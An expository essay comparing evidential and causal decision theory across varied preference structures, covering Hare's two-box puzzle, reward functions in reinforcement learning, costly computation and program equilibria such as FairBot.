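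Wells has a scheme that costs evidentialists money. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box, so paying seems absurd. A reliable predictor has already guessed which she will do and set a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and he predicted that she would take it for free, the light is on.
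- If it contains the invoice and he predicted that she would pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, he tossed a coin to decide.

The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If an evidentialist sees that the light is on, her paying $3,000 would mean that the box contains the cheque, since the light is never on when he predicted payment and the box holds the invoice. Her taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free would mean that it contains the invoice, while paying would leave a one-in-three chance of the cheque. The evidential expected utilities are:

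| | Pays $3,000 | Takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | ⅔ × 6,000 − ⅓ × 4,000 = 2,667 |
| Light off | ⅓ × 3,000 − ⅔ × 7,000 = −3,667 | −4,000 |

The evidentialist would pay the $3,000 in either case. She knows this before looking, and she also knows that players who always pay lose $2,000 on average. So she gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average overall. A causalist looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both players the same odds, so Wells argues that the evidentialist can't complain that she was offered less.

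The evidentialist's best defence is that she could avoid the loss by committing in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells accepts that EDT would favour this plan if it were available, but replies that the causalist can't commit either and still does better. That is a fair answer in this game, but in the seller's game the causalist loses because she can't commit in advance, while the evidentialist buys nothing. Each side can therefore point to a game in which the other pays for an option it didn't need. Neither player has cyclic or incomplete preferences, and both rank lotteries over money by expected value.

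### A repair that changes how the theory uses values

So far the disagreement has been about probabilities, but some proposed solutions change more than those. Wedgwood considers a case of Andy Egan's in which someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, but not if she has to die for it. She is almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button.

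| | She is a psychopath | She isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | −90 | 10 |
| Doesn't press | 0 | 0 |

If she initially thinks her chance of being a psychopath is below 10%, pressing has positive causal expected utility, so CDT favours it. Pressing seems plainly irrational to Wedgwood, since it would show her that she is about to die. But he thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, so he can't simply adopt EDT.

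One suggestion requires a choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent supposes that she has made it. This doesn't help her, because neither option is ratifiable. Not pressing looks better if she supposes that she will press, since she would then be a psychopath, and pressing looks better if she supposes that she won't, since she would then not be one.

Wedgwood's theory keeps EDT's conditional probabilities but replaces utility with *comparative value*, which measures how an option compares with the alternatives within the same state. It ignores how much better one state is than another, since the agent can't choose which state she is in. The simplest measure subtracts the value of the other option. Pressing scores −90, because if she presses she is almost certainly a psychopath. Not pressing scores −10, because if she doesn't press she almost certainly isn't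 one and has missed a gain of 10, so she shouldn't press. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000, whatever the predictor has done, so she should two-box.

Wedgwood therefore objects to how expected utility theory uses values, as well as to its probabilities, and he says that his own theory is not a version of it. This counts against the idea that P_A is the only thing to dispute. He doesn't blame the agent's preferences, since he accepts the −90 and the 10 as given. But his method needs the sizes of those numbers, because a ranking of the outcomes alone wouldn't show whether the loss from pressing is greater than the gain she misses by not pressing.

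## Whether the puzzles survive when the preferences change

Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma with an exact copy is a good test of whether the problems arise however preferences are encoded. The agent gets 3 if it defects and the copy cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates and the copy defects. EDT favours cooperating and CDT favours defecting. We can change one feature of the agent's preferences at a time and see whether the two theories still disagree. The calculations apply published decision rules to this dilemma's payoffs, but they don't come from the works that propose those rules.

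### A ranking without numbers

Suppose the agent can rank the four outcomes but can't say how much better one is than another. Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree when the agent faces an exact copy, because each theory's argument uses only the order of the payoffs. The same is true in Evidential Blackmail, and in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect.

If the opponent is only similar to the agent, the evidentialist needs numbers. Let q be the probability that the opponent makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Under EDT,

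EU(cooperate) = q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q

EU(defect) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

so the agent should cooperate if q is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that it "seems prudent" to cooperate with an opponent who matches the agent 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so EDT agrees with them.

If we raise the top payoff from 3 to 10, defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The evidentialist now defects, as the causalist does, and will cooperate only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The four outcomes are still in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't determine what an evidentialist should do at 90%, or even whether the two theories disagree.

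The evidentialist cooperates whenever

q / (1 − q) > (best − worst) / (second best − third best).

The right-hand side is a ratio of utility differences. The VNM theorem fixes this ratio, but a ranking alone allows any value greater than 1. An evidentialist with only a ranking therefore knows that she should defect if q is at most 0.5 and cooperate if q is 1. For every value in between, some utilities that fit her ranking favour cooperating and others favour defecting.

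*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a prison version of the dilemma. A suspect who confesses goes free if her partner stays silent, and gets five years if he confesses too. If she stays silent, she gets one year if he is also silent and eight if he confesses. She thinks he is 80% likely to choose as she does. Confessing then means an expected 0.8 × 5 = 4 years in prison, and staying silent means 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. If every year is equally bad, EDT favours silence and CDT favours confessing. Her outcomes have the same order as in Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma, but the probability of a match above which EDT favours silence is lower, at two thirds. An evidentialist whose opponent matches her 70% of the time would therefore stay silent here and defect in the original dilemma.

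CDT's advice needs no numbers in these cases because one act dominates the other. Without dominance, a causalist may need numbers too, but one of CDT's own puzzles requires only a preference for living over dying. In *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death, a very good predictor who has already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. The more the man leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death will be waiting there, and the better Damascus looks. Whichever city he settles on, CDT then favours the other.

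### Caution and the worst case

An agent who follows Buchak's formula can violate independence. Suppose she uses r(p) = p³, which makes her more cautious than the agent with r(p) = p² who made the Allais choices. If she uses evidential probabilities, the value of each act is:

cooperate: 0 + q³ × (2 − 0) = 2q³

defect: 1 + (1 − q)³ × (3 − 1) = 1 + 2(1 − q)³

She cooperates if q is above about 0.80. She defects against an opponent who matches her 78% of the time, but an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would cooperate.

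More caution doesn't always raise the threshold. With r(p) = p², it stays at exactly 0.75. With r(p) = √p, which describes someone attracted to long shots, it rises to about 0.83. When q is high, someone may defect because they fear the small risk of the worst payoff from cooperating, or because they are attracted to the small chance of the best payoff from defecting.

If she uses causal probabilities, she defects whatever probability p she gives to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p³ and defecting is worth 1 + 2p³, so defecting is better by 1. Changing the risk function doesn't alter this difference.

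In *Decision Theory*, Buchak treats the choice between evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) as separate from the choice of an attitude to risk. She counts both EDT and CDT as expected utility theory, whereas an attitude to risk changes how the agent combines probabilities with utilities. A cautious agent can therefore use either theory's probabilities, and her caution gives her no obvious reason to prefer one theory to the other.

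Some agents might care only about the worst that could happen. This rule violates both continuity and independence, and it needs only a ranking. Against an exact copy, the theories still disagree:

- On the evidential reading, the agent counts only outcomes in which the copy does the same. The worst result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so it cooperates.
- On the causal reading, the copy might do either thing whatever the agent does. The worst result of cooperating is 0 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so it defects.

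If there is one chance in a billion that the copy will choose differently, then on the evidential reading cooperating can yield 0, while defecting still guarantees at least 1. The agent therefore defects on both readings, and the puzzle disappears. The puzzle in Newcomb's problem also disappears if the predictor is even slightly fallible, because only someone who leaves the £1,000 behind can end up with nothing.

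Extreme caution has nearly the same effect. If we raise probabilities to the tenth power instead of cubing them, the threshold is about 0.93, and with the hundredth power it is about 0.993. The higher the power, the closer an opponent must be to an exact copy before the agent cooperates. Worst-case choice is a way of ranking lotteries, so it is an exception to a claim about all preferences, even though it may be unreasonable to let a one-in-a-billion outcome decide the choice.

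### Preferences with gaps

Suppose an agent has two utility functions that differ only in the value they give the top payoff, which is 3 in one and 10 in the other. The agent prefers one act to another only if the first ranks higher under both functions.

| Chance that the opponent matches | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | Defect | Defect |
| Between 75% and about 91% | No preference | Defect |
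| Above about 91% | Cooperate | Defect |

In the middle range the disagreement is milder, since EDT permits both acts and CDT requires defecting.

A gap between the outcomes themselves can have this effect even with an exact copy. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album will keep the egg if both players cooperate and the album if both defect. If only she defects, she gets the egg and a dollar. If only she cooperates, she gets the album but loses a dollar. Defecting makes her a dollar better off whatever the copy does, so CDT favours it. An evidentialist has to compare the egg with the album and has no preference between them.

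### Hare's two boxes

Gaps also create their own puzzle, which Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) introduced and Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) presents as a choice between two closed boxes. A traveller has a gap between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't close it. A fair coin toss has determined which voucher is in the larger box and which is in the regular box. The larger box also contains a dollar.

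| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski holiday and $1 | Beach holiday and $1 |
| Regular box | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

Each box offers an even chance of either holiday, and the larger box adds a dollar. Hare cautiously favours *Prospectism*, the view that an agent should choose the option with the best lottery over outcomes. Suppose one of her utility functions gives skiing 10 and the beach 6, the other reverses these numbers, and a dollar adds 0.01. The larger box is worth 8.01 on both functions and the regular box is worth 8, so under Prospectism she must take the larger box.

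But she can also think about how the coin landed. If it landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the beach with a dollar and skiing. She has no preference in either case. She knows that she wouldn't prefer the larger box if she could see inside both, so it seems odd that rationality should require her to take it.

This conflict doesn't arise with complete preferences. If she were indifferent between the holidays, the dollar would make her prefer the larger box's contents whichever way the coin had landed. If she preferred skiing by more than a dollar, she would prefer the larger box after heads and the regular box after tails, so she couldn't say that she would never prefer the larger one.

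In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody shows that the conflict involves four principles that can't all be true if gaps are rational. One could add a third option, the larger box without its dollar.

- *Neutrality*: if two options offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, she should be indifferent between them. So she should be indifferent between the regular box and the larger box without its dollar.
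- *Strict dominance*: she should prefer an option that gives a better outcome in every state. So she should prefer the larger box with the dollar to the same box without it.
- *Sensitivity to sweetening*: if she prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she should prefer X to Z. So she should prefer the larger box with the dollar to the regular box.
- *Never worse*: if there is no state in which she prefers X's outcome to Y's, rationality doesn't require her to prefer X to Y. So she needn't prefer the larger box with the dollar to the regular box.

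Most of the debate is about Neutrality and Never Worse. Hare, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Ralf Bader defend views close to Neutrality. Miriam Schoenfield defends a view close to Never Worse, as do Adam Bales and his colleagues. Doody thinks the best argument for each principle counts against the other. Neutrality is attractive if states matter only because they determine the outcomes and their probabilities, and Never Worse is if it also matters what the agent can know about how her options actually compare.

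### Two similar disputes

Schoenfield argues that decision theory is supposed to help people get what they value. If the traveller knows that the larger box won't give her anything she values more, a theory that forbids the regular box demands something beyond that. In his 2019 paper, Doody replies that some familiar theories already violate this principle. In Newcomb's problem, the player knows that taking both boxes would get her £1,000 more than taking one, yet EDT favours taking one. A Prospectist can say, as an evidentialist does, that rationality isn't a matter of comparing results state by state. Doody thinks EDT is wrong, so he takes the comparison to show only that Schoenfield can't treat her principle as common ground.

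Both disputes also involve a better-informed adviser. *The Limits of Kindness*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a later book by Hare, explains that the rival to Prospectism is *Deferentialism*. On this view, you may adopt the attitude you know you would have if you knew more. The causalist's imagined friend, who has seen inside the blue box, plays a similar part in Newcomb's problem.

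Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that deference of this kind isn't always rational. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. If she knew how the coin would land, she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it may still be irrational for her to bet. They do allow deference when the agent knows which gamble's outcome she would prefer if fully informed. A causalist could accept this restriction, follow the friend's advice in Newcomb's problem and still insist on the larger box in Hare's. In Newcomb's problem the friend always prefers that the player take both boxes, whereas in Hare's a friend who had looked inside the traveller's boxes would have no preference.

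The two disputes also have different sources. The traveller's choice doesn't affect the coin or provide any evidence about it, so EDT and CDT attach the same lottery to each box. Everyone agrees about what would happen if she took either box, and the dispute is over whether the lottery is all that matters in an act. Soares and Fallenstein's diagnosis, that the difficulty lies in working out what would happen under each act, therefore doesn't fit Hare's problem.

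### Attempts to settle Hare's problem

Doody accepts that Hare has a reply to Schoenfield. The extra dollar is a reason to take the larger box, and the traveller has no reason to prefer the regular one, since anything she could say for it is also true of the larger box. Doody's main objection to Prospectism is a case in which she does have an opposing reason.

She can pay 15 cents for the larger box or roll a die. One number on the die gives her the regular box and the other five give her the larger one. If she pays, she gets a holiday and a net 85 cents. If she rolls, she gets a holiday and a five-in-six chance of a dollar, which is worth about 83 cents on average. Prospectism therefore requires her to pay. But if she rolls and gets the larger box, she is 15 cents better off than if she had paid, and if she gets the regular box, she has no preference between that result and the result of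 paying. Rolling can't turn out worse by her own preferences and will probably turn out better, so Doody thinks she may roll.

Doody uses Buchak's formula to check whether someone who likes risk could agree with Prospectism and still roll the die. Such a person could if they liked risk enough to prefer the chance of a dollar to a certain 85 cents, but a slight taste for risk wouldn't be enough.

It is tempting to go further and say that she *should* prefer an option that never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule leads to a cycle. Here is their example with the two holidays and three equally likely states:

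| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | Ski and $1 | Beach | Ski |
| Ticket Y | Ski | Ski and $1 | Beach |
| Ticket Z | Beach | Ski | Ski and $1 |

X gives a better result than Y in state 1, and she has no preference between their results in the other two states, so under the rule she should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Y to Z because of state 2, and Z to X because of state 3. Yet the tickets offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Doody rejects the stronger rule because of cycles like this and argues only that choosing such options is permissible. Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons for the permission are equally good reasons for the preference.

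They side with Prospectism about the larger box, and their argument doesn't require comparing the holidays. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone eats an apple or poison. It shouldn't matter to her which side gives her the apple and which the poison, since the apple is better in every respect. The same is true of an orange and poison. They use transitivity and a form of independence to prove from these two judgements that it also shouldn't matter which side gives her the apple and which the orange. If we replace the fruit with the holidays, the two boxes are equally good without the dollar, so the dollar makes the larger box better. Someone who rejects independence, as Buchak does, can resist the proof.

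Another attractive principle, *negative dominance*, is that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one of its outcomes to at least one of the other's. Lederman (2023) shows that this principle holds for complete preferences but conflicts with independence for incomplete ones, and develops a consistent theory that keeps the principle and gives up independence. Francis and Gustafsson would give up the principle instead. They compare a certain job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly might prefer the certain job because it is better on average in both respects, even if she has no preference between it and either possible result of the gamble.

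### Preferences that go in a circle

Maurice, who prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home, can still face the copy dilemma. Suppose he plays against an exact copy for these destinations:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice cooperates | Rome | Home |
| Maurice defects | Home | Mountains |

If the copy cooperates, defecting gets him home instead of Rome. If the copy defects, defecting gets him the mountains instead of home. He prefers the result of defecting in both cases, so a causalist with his preferences defects. An evidentialist with his preferences knows the copy will do whatever he does, prefers Rome to the mountains, and cooperates. Someone with transitive preferences couldn't face this dilemma with only three destinations, because home would have to be both the best and the worst of them.

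The example works because the exact-copy dilemma depends on only three comparisons. The agent must prefer defecting if the copy cooperates, prefer defecting if the copy defects, and prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agent's other preferences can be missing or contradict these three.

With an imperfect copy, an evidentialist would have to compare lotteries over the destinations, and Maurice's three preferences don't determine which lottery he prefers. His preferences are also a problem without a copy or predictor, because if he can choose freely among all three destinations, he prefers another to whichever one he picks.

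### Agents who face no conflict

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has no dilemma, since both acts are equally good under either theory. An agent that cares only about which act it performs has no dilemma either. If it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 0, whatever the copy does, cooperating is better under both theories.

Less extreme preferences can also remove the conflict. Suppose the agent keeps the original payoffs but gets additional utility b from the act of cooperating. Against an exact copy, an evidentialist compares 2 + b with 1, and a causalist compares 2p + b with 2p + 1. If b is greater than 1, both cooperate, and if it is less than −1, both defect. They disagree only when b is between −1 and 1.

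Caring about the copy can have the same effect. If the agent values the copy's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 4 when the copy cooperates and 3 when it defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2. Even a causalist then cooperates. Valuing the copy's payoff more than half as much as its own is enough. These agents can satisfy all four VNM axioms, so having a utility function doesn't guarantee that a particular problem will be a puzzle.

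Caring about the act is a new preference, not another way of encoding the original ones. We can see this by replacing the copy with a coin toss that is independent of the agent's choice. An agent that cares only about the original payoffs will then defect under either theory, while an agent with b = 2 will still cooperate, giving up a payoff of 1 to do so. If we could add a term like b to the description of any agent, we could explain away every Newcomb-like problem, just as redescribing outcomes can explain away every violation of the axioms.

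An agent that escapes one dilemma may still face another. If b is 2 and we multiply the payoffs by ten, evidentialists and causalists disagree again. If an agent cares only about Rome and home, we can replace the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 with tickets that give a 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% chance of Rome. For any agent with VNM preferences, we can construct a copy dilemma in which the theories disagree, as long as the agent cares more about some difference between the available prizes than about which act it performs.

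So a narrower version of the footnote's claim holds. EDT and CDT give conflicting advice even to an agent without a utility function, provided it has the three preferences that also trouble Maurice and faces an opponent certain to make the same choice it does. If the opponent might choose differently, whether the theories conflict can depend on how much better some outcomes are than others and on how the agent treats risk.

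## Cases where the encoding changes what the agent does or gets

Ada, Boris, Clara and Dan stored the same preferences in different ways and always booked the same trips. But their storage could hold everything they cared about, their thinking took no time or resources, and the dealer saw only their choices. Without these conditions, the encoding can affect what an agent does and how well it fares.

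### Rewards that add up step by step

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a number, called a reward, after each step. According to Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. A utility function can assign a number to a whole history, meaning everything the agent observes and does. The usual kind of reward function assigns a number to each step without regard to earlier ones. It is far more compact, but it can't express all the same preferences.

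Suppose a traveller chooses between the museum and the beach each day, on Monday and Tuesday. Her utility is 1 if she visits both places and 0 if she goes to the same place twice. She ranks lotteries over the four itineraries by expected utility, so she satisfies the VNM axioms. Yet her utilities can't be written as the sum of a reward for Monday's place and a reward for Tuesday's, even if the same place can earn different rewards on different days. There are four possible rewards, one for each place on each day. The two varied itineraries together include each reward once, and so do the two repetitive ones. The two pairs must therefore have the same total, but her utilities add up to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

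This is a version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021), which also gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether any reward function captures a given task.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify the conditions that an agent's preferences must meet in addition to the VNM axioms. One is *memorylessness*: if the agent prefers one continuation to another, she must prefer it whatever happened earlier. They prove that preferences over histories satisfy this condition and the VNM axioms exactly when two numbers for each step are enough to represent them:

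u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step)·u(rest).

Here r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier. The variety-seeking traveller fails the condition because she prefers the beach after a day at the museum and the museum after a day at the beach.

A plain sum of rewards needs every multiplier to be 1, which requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*. It implies that earlier steps can't change how much later ones matter. Suppose inviting a friend costs the traveller 1 unit of utility but doubles the value of every later day, and a day in Rome is worth 3. Inviting the friend and then going to Rome is worth −1 + 2 × 3 = 5. Now compare two gambles:

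- an even chance of inviting the friend and going to Rome, or of doing nothing, which is worth 2.5;
- an even chance of going to Rome alone, or of inviting the friend and then going nowhere, which is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

If rewards simply added up, both gambles would be worth 1. Her preferences are memoryless, since she always wants the better continuation, but a plain sum of rewards can't represent them.

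*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a single axiom that also covers discounting. For each step there must be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that putting the step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ. The paper proves that preferences satisfy this axiom and the VNM axioms exactly when a reward and a discount for each step can represent them. The traveller with the friend violates the new axiom because her multiplier is 2.

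The VNM axioms alone guarantee one kind of reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. The variety-seeking traveller would get a reward of 1 on Tuesday for going somewhere new. But these rewards generally require a complete memory of the past, so an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute them.

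The usual reply is to put more information into the agent's present state. If "Tuesday after the museum" and "Tuesday after the beach" are different states, an ordinary reward function can express the traveller's taste for variety. But the number of states may grow quickly. On the last day of a ten-day trip with two options a day, she could have any of 512 different pasts.

A dislike of variance is a less convincing counterexample. In a case from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. It values a gamble at its average minus three times its variance. Always taking the second 1 is worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first result guarantees a total of 1, so the agent has to remember the first result. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of their new axiom, but these preferences also violate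 independence. The agent prefers 1 to 0, yet it values an even chance of the two at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is less than the value of a guaranteed 0.

Preferences that violate continuity need more than one number even for a single choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem. If an agent satisfies the other three VNM axioms, we can represent her preferences by a list of utilities and compare lotteries by the first utility, using each later one only to break ties. If her preferences over sequences of events are also memoryless, each event has a list of rewards and a matrix replaces the multiplier.

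They also give a condition, *Safety First*, under which the list has two entries. One outcome must be so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery that has no chance of it. The agent first minimises the chance of this disaster and then maximises expected reward. Suppose one route has a 1% chance of disaster and earns nothing, and another has a 1.1% chance and earns 1,000 on average. The agent takes the first. An ordinary reward function would lead to the same choice if the penalty for disaster were more than 1,000 / 0.001 = 1,000,000. But if the risks differed by only one in a billion, the penalty would have to exceed a trillion. No finite penalty works for every pair of routes, though a large enough one works for any finite set of routes.

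### One act under two descriptions

In 1982 McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group saw how many of every 100 patients would be alive:

| | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Another group saw how many would be dead, so 90 became 10, 68 became 32, and so on. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

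If outcomes are fixed in advance, both groups faced the same choice. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start instead with the words in which people understand their options. They treat the objects of choice as simple programs, such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". The condition in such a program is a sentence, and the agent may not realise that two sentences describe the same event.

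Their theorem derives states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from preferences over these programs. Its main condition is a *cancellation* axiom. In the simplest form of the axiom, if two lists contain the same choices in a different order, the agent can't prefer every choice in one list to the choice in the same position in the other. The form needed for the theorem compares the programs' results under each combination of true and false sentences that the agent considers possible. If her preferences are also complete, one probability function and one utility function are enough to represent them.

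What she considers possible depends on her *theory*, the set of sentences she takes for granted. If her theory includes "90 live exactly when 10 die" and the other equivalences, she must make the same choice in both versions of the cancer problem. Otherwise she can satisfy the axioms and still choose differently in the two versions.

To see how, let L be the description in terms of survival and D the description in terms of deaths. Suppose a patient who hasn't connected them thinks two states equally likely:

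| | L true, D false | L false, D true |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1 | 0 |
| Radiation | 0 | 1 |

If she supposes that L is true, only the first state remains and she chooses surgery. If she supposes that D is true, she chooses radiation. She maximises expected utility both times, although simple subtraction from 100 shows that both states are impossible.

This makes it harder to treat outcomes as given. Surgery has a utility of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so it can't count as a single outcome with a single utility. In their proof, Blume and colleagues first let utility depend on the state and then divide the outcomes more finely to remove the dependence. They warn that expected utility doesn't come "for free" in this way. It makes sense to talk about the agent's beliefs and desires here only if the outcomes in the representation have some independent justification.

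The probabilities and utilities are also much less definite than in the VNM theorem. Suppose there are two basic acts, *a* and *b*, and one sentence, *t*. The agent likes *a* best, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*", then "if *t* then *b* else *a*", and *b* least. Her preferences fit any probability of *t* above one half and any utilities that rank the outcome of *a* above that of *b*.

An agent with unlimited time could reasonably be expected to notice when two descriptions are equivalent, for example that "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" means the same as "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))". For agents with limited time, Blume and colleagues allow states that break the rules of logic. They note that checking whether a sentence is consistent with the agent's theory is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Whether an agent should check then depends on how much time checking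 would take.

### When thinking costs something

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, imagine a player who must say whether a random odd number is prime. A correct answer earns $2 and a wrong one costs $1,000, but she can pass and receive $1. If thinking is free, she should work out the answer however long the number is. In practice, most people would pass once the number became long enough. Guessing is better than passing only if her probability p of being right satisfies

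2p − 1,000(1 − p) > 1,

which means that p must be above 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%.

In their detailed version, the number lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, and the player chooses a computer program to answer for her. A program that takes less than two units of time costs nothing, and a slower one costs $2. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, while testing whether the number is prime takes more than two. About one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime, so the programs earn these amounts after costs:

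| Program | Number is prime | Number is composite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | $2 | −$1,000 | about −$971 |
| Always answer "composite" | −$1,000 | $2 | about −$27 |
| Test the number, then answer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always pass | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The best program always passes, but for any particular number, one of the programs that print a fixed answer would earn $2. In a standard game, where computation doesn't reduce the payoff, a strategy that is best on average is also best given each piece of private information a player might receive. This isn't true here because working out which fixed answer to print requires running the test, which reduces the payoff too much to be worthwhile.

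If another player had a test that finished within the free time and was wrong less often than once in 1,002 numbers, she would do better to use it than to pass. Two people who want money equally can therefore give different answers and earn different amounts because they have different algorithms.

When computing takes time and effort, information can also be valuable even if it is worthless under the standard theory. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Halpern and Pass describe a valuable secret number locked in a safe. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell the first 20. These digits don't change the probabilities of what the secret number is. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so people would clearly pay for them.

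If utilities include a penalty for computation, a game may have no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If the penalty for randomising is larger than the penalty for always playing the same move, each player does better by switching to a fixed move that is a best reply to the other's strategy. But if neither randomises, at least one can do better by changing her move.

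The utility lost to computation can also make the encoding of preferences matter. Ada needed four operations to value a pair of lotteries, and Boris, with his rescaled utilities, needed ten. Suppose each operation uses up 0.002 on Ada's scale, and working out the answer is worth 0.01 more on average than taking Oslo without thinking. Ada would lose only 0.008 by calculating, so she calculates. Boris would lose the equivalent of 0.02, so he takes Oslo without calculating.

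Halpern and Pass still treat the agent as an expected utility maximiser. It chooses among algorithms, and its utility depends on both the result and the complexity of getting it, so Ada's trip after four operations and Boris's after ten are different outcomes. However, Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any strategy a program can carry out becomes the best one if complexity reduces utility in a suitable way. We therefore need independent evidence about how much thinking reduces utility. Their model also assumes that players know how much running each program would reduce their utility and can choose the best one without any further loss, which avoids the problem of how long to spend deciding how to decide.

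### Programs that read each other

Other people may respond to an agent's code as well as to its choices. Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, illustrates the idea with IsMeBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. With the payoffs used earlier, two IsMeBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against IsMeBot gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

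This cooperation is fragile because it requires the two programs to have identical text. If someone adds a comment to one copy, both programs defect and get 1 each, even though the computer ignores comments when it runs a program. The same thing happens if one copy stores its utilities as u and the other as 10u + 5, although both represent the same preferences.

A better program would respond to what its opponent does and ignore irrelevant details of the opponent's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz and colleagues present FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from *Löb's theorem*: if Peano arithmetic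 proves "if C is provable, then C is true", it also proves C.

Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If C is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so C is true. Arithmetic can prove this by examining FairBot's code, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of C itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) outlines why the theorem holds, using a sentence that refers to itself:

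1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then C".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then C" is provable, and so is "S is provable". Together they give a proof of C, so FairBot cooperates and C is true.
3. Step 2 shows that if S is provable, then C. That is equivalent to S, so we have proved S.
4. Since S is provable, C follows.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument to show that two FairBots form an equilibrium. A player could get more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that the player cooperates, so this can't happen if arithmetic proves only true statements.

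FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system. This partly answers the question Soares and Fallenstein raised about recognising an algorithm in an unfamiliar form, because FairBot only has to prove what the algorithm will do, not recognise it.

The way a program reaches its choice can still matter. For example, one program cooperates unless arithmetic contains a contradiction. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, this program always cooperates. But Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so FairBot can't prove that the program will cooperate. FairBot therefore defects, and the program gets 0. CooperateBot, which cooperates without checking anything, gets 2 from FairBot. Both programs cooperate with every opponent, but FairBot can prove this only about CooperateBot. The example is idealised,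 since it assumes that programs can complete endless searches for proofs, but Critch extends cooperation by proof to programs with limited searches.

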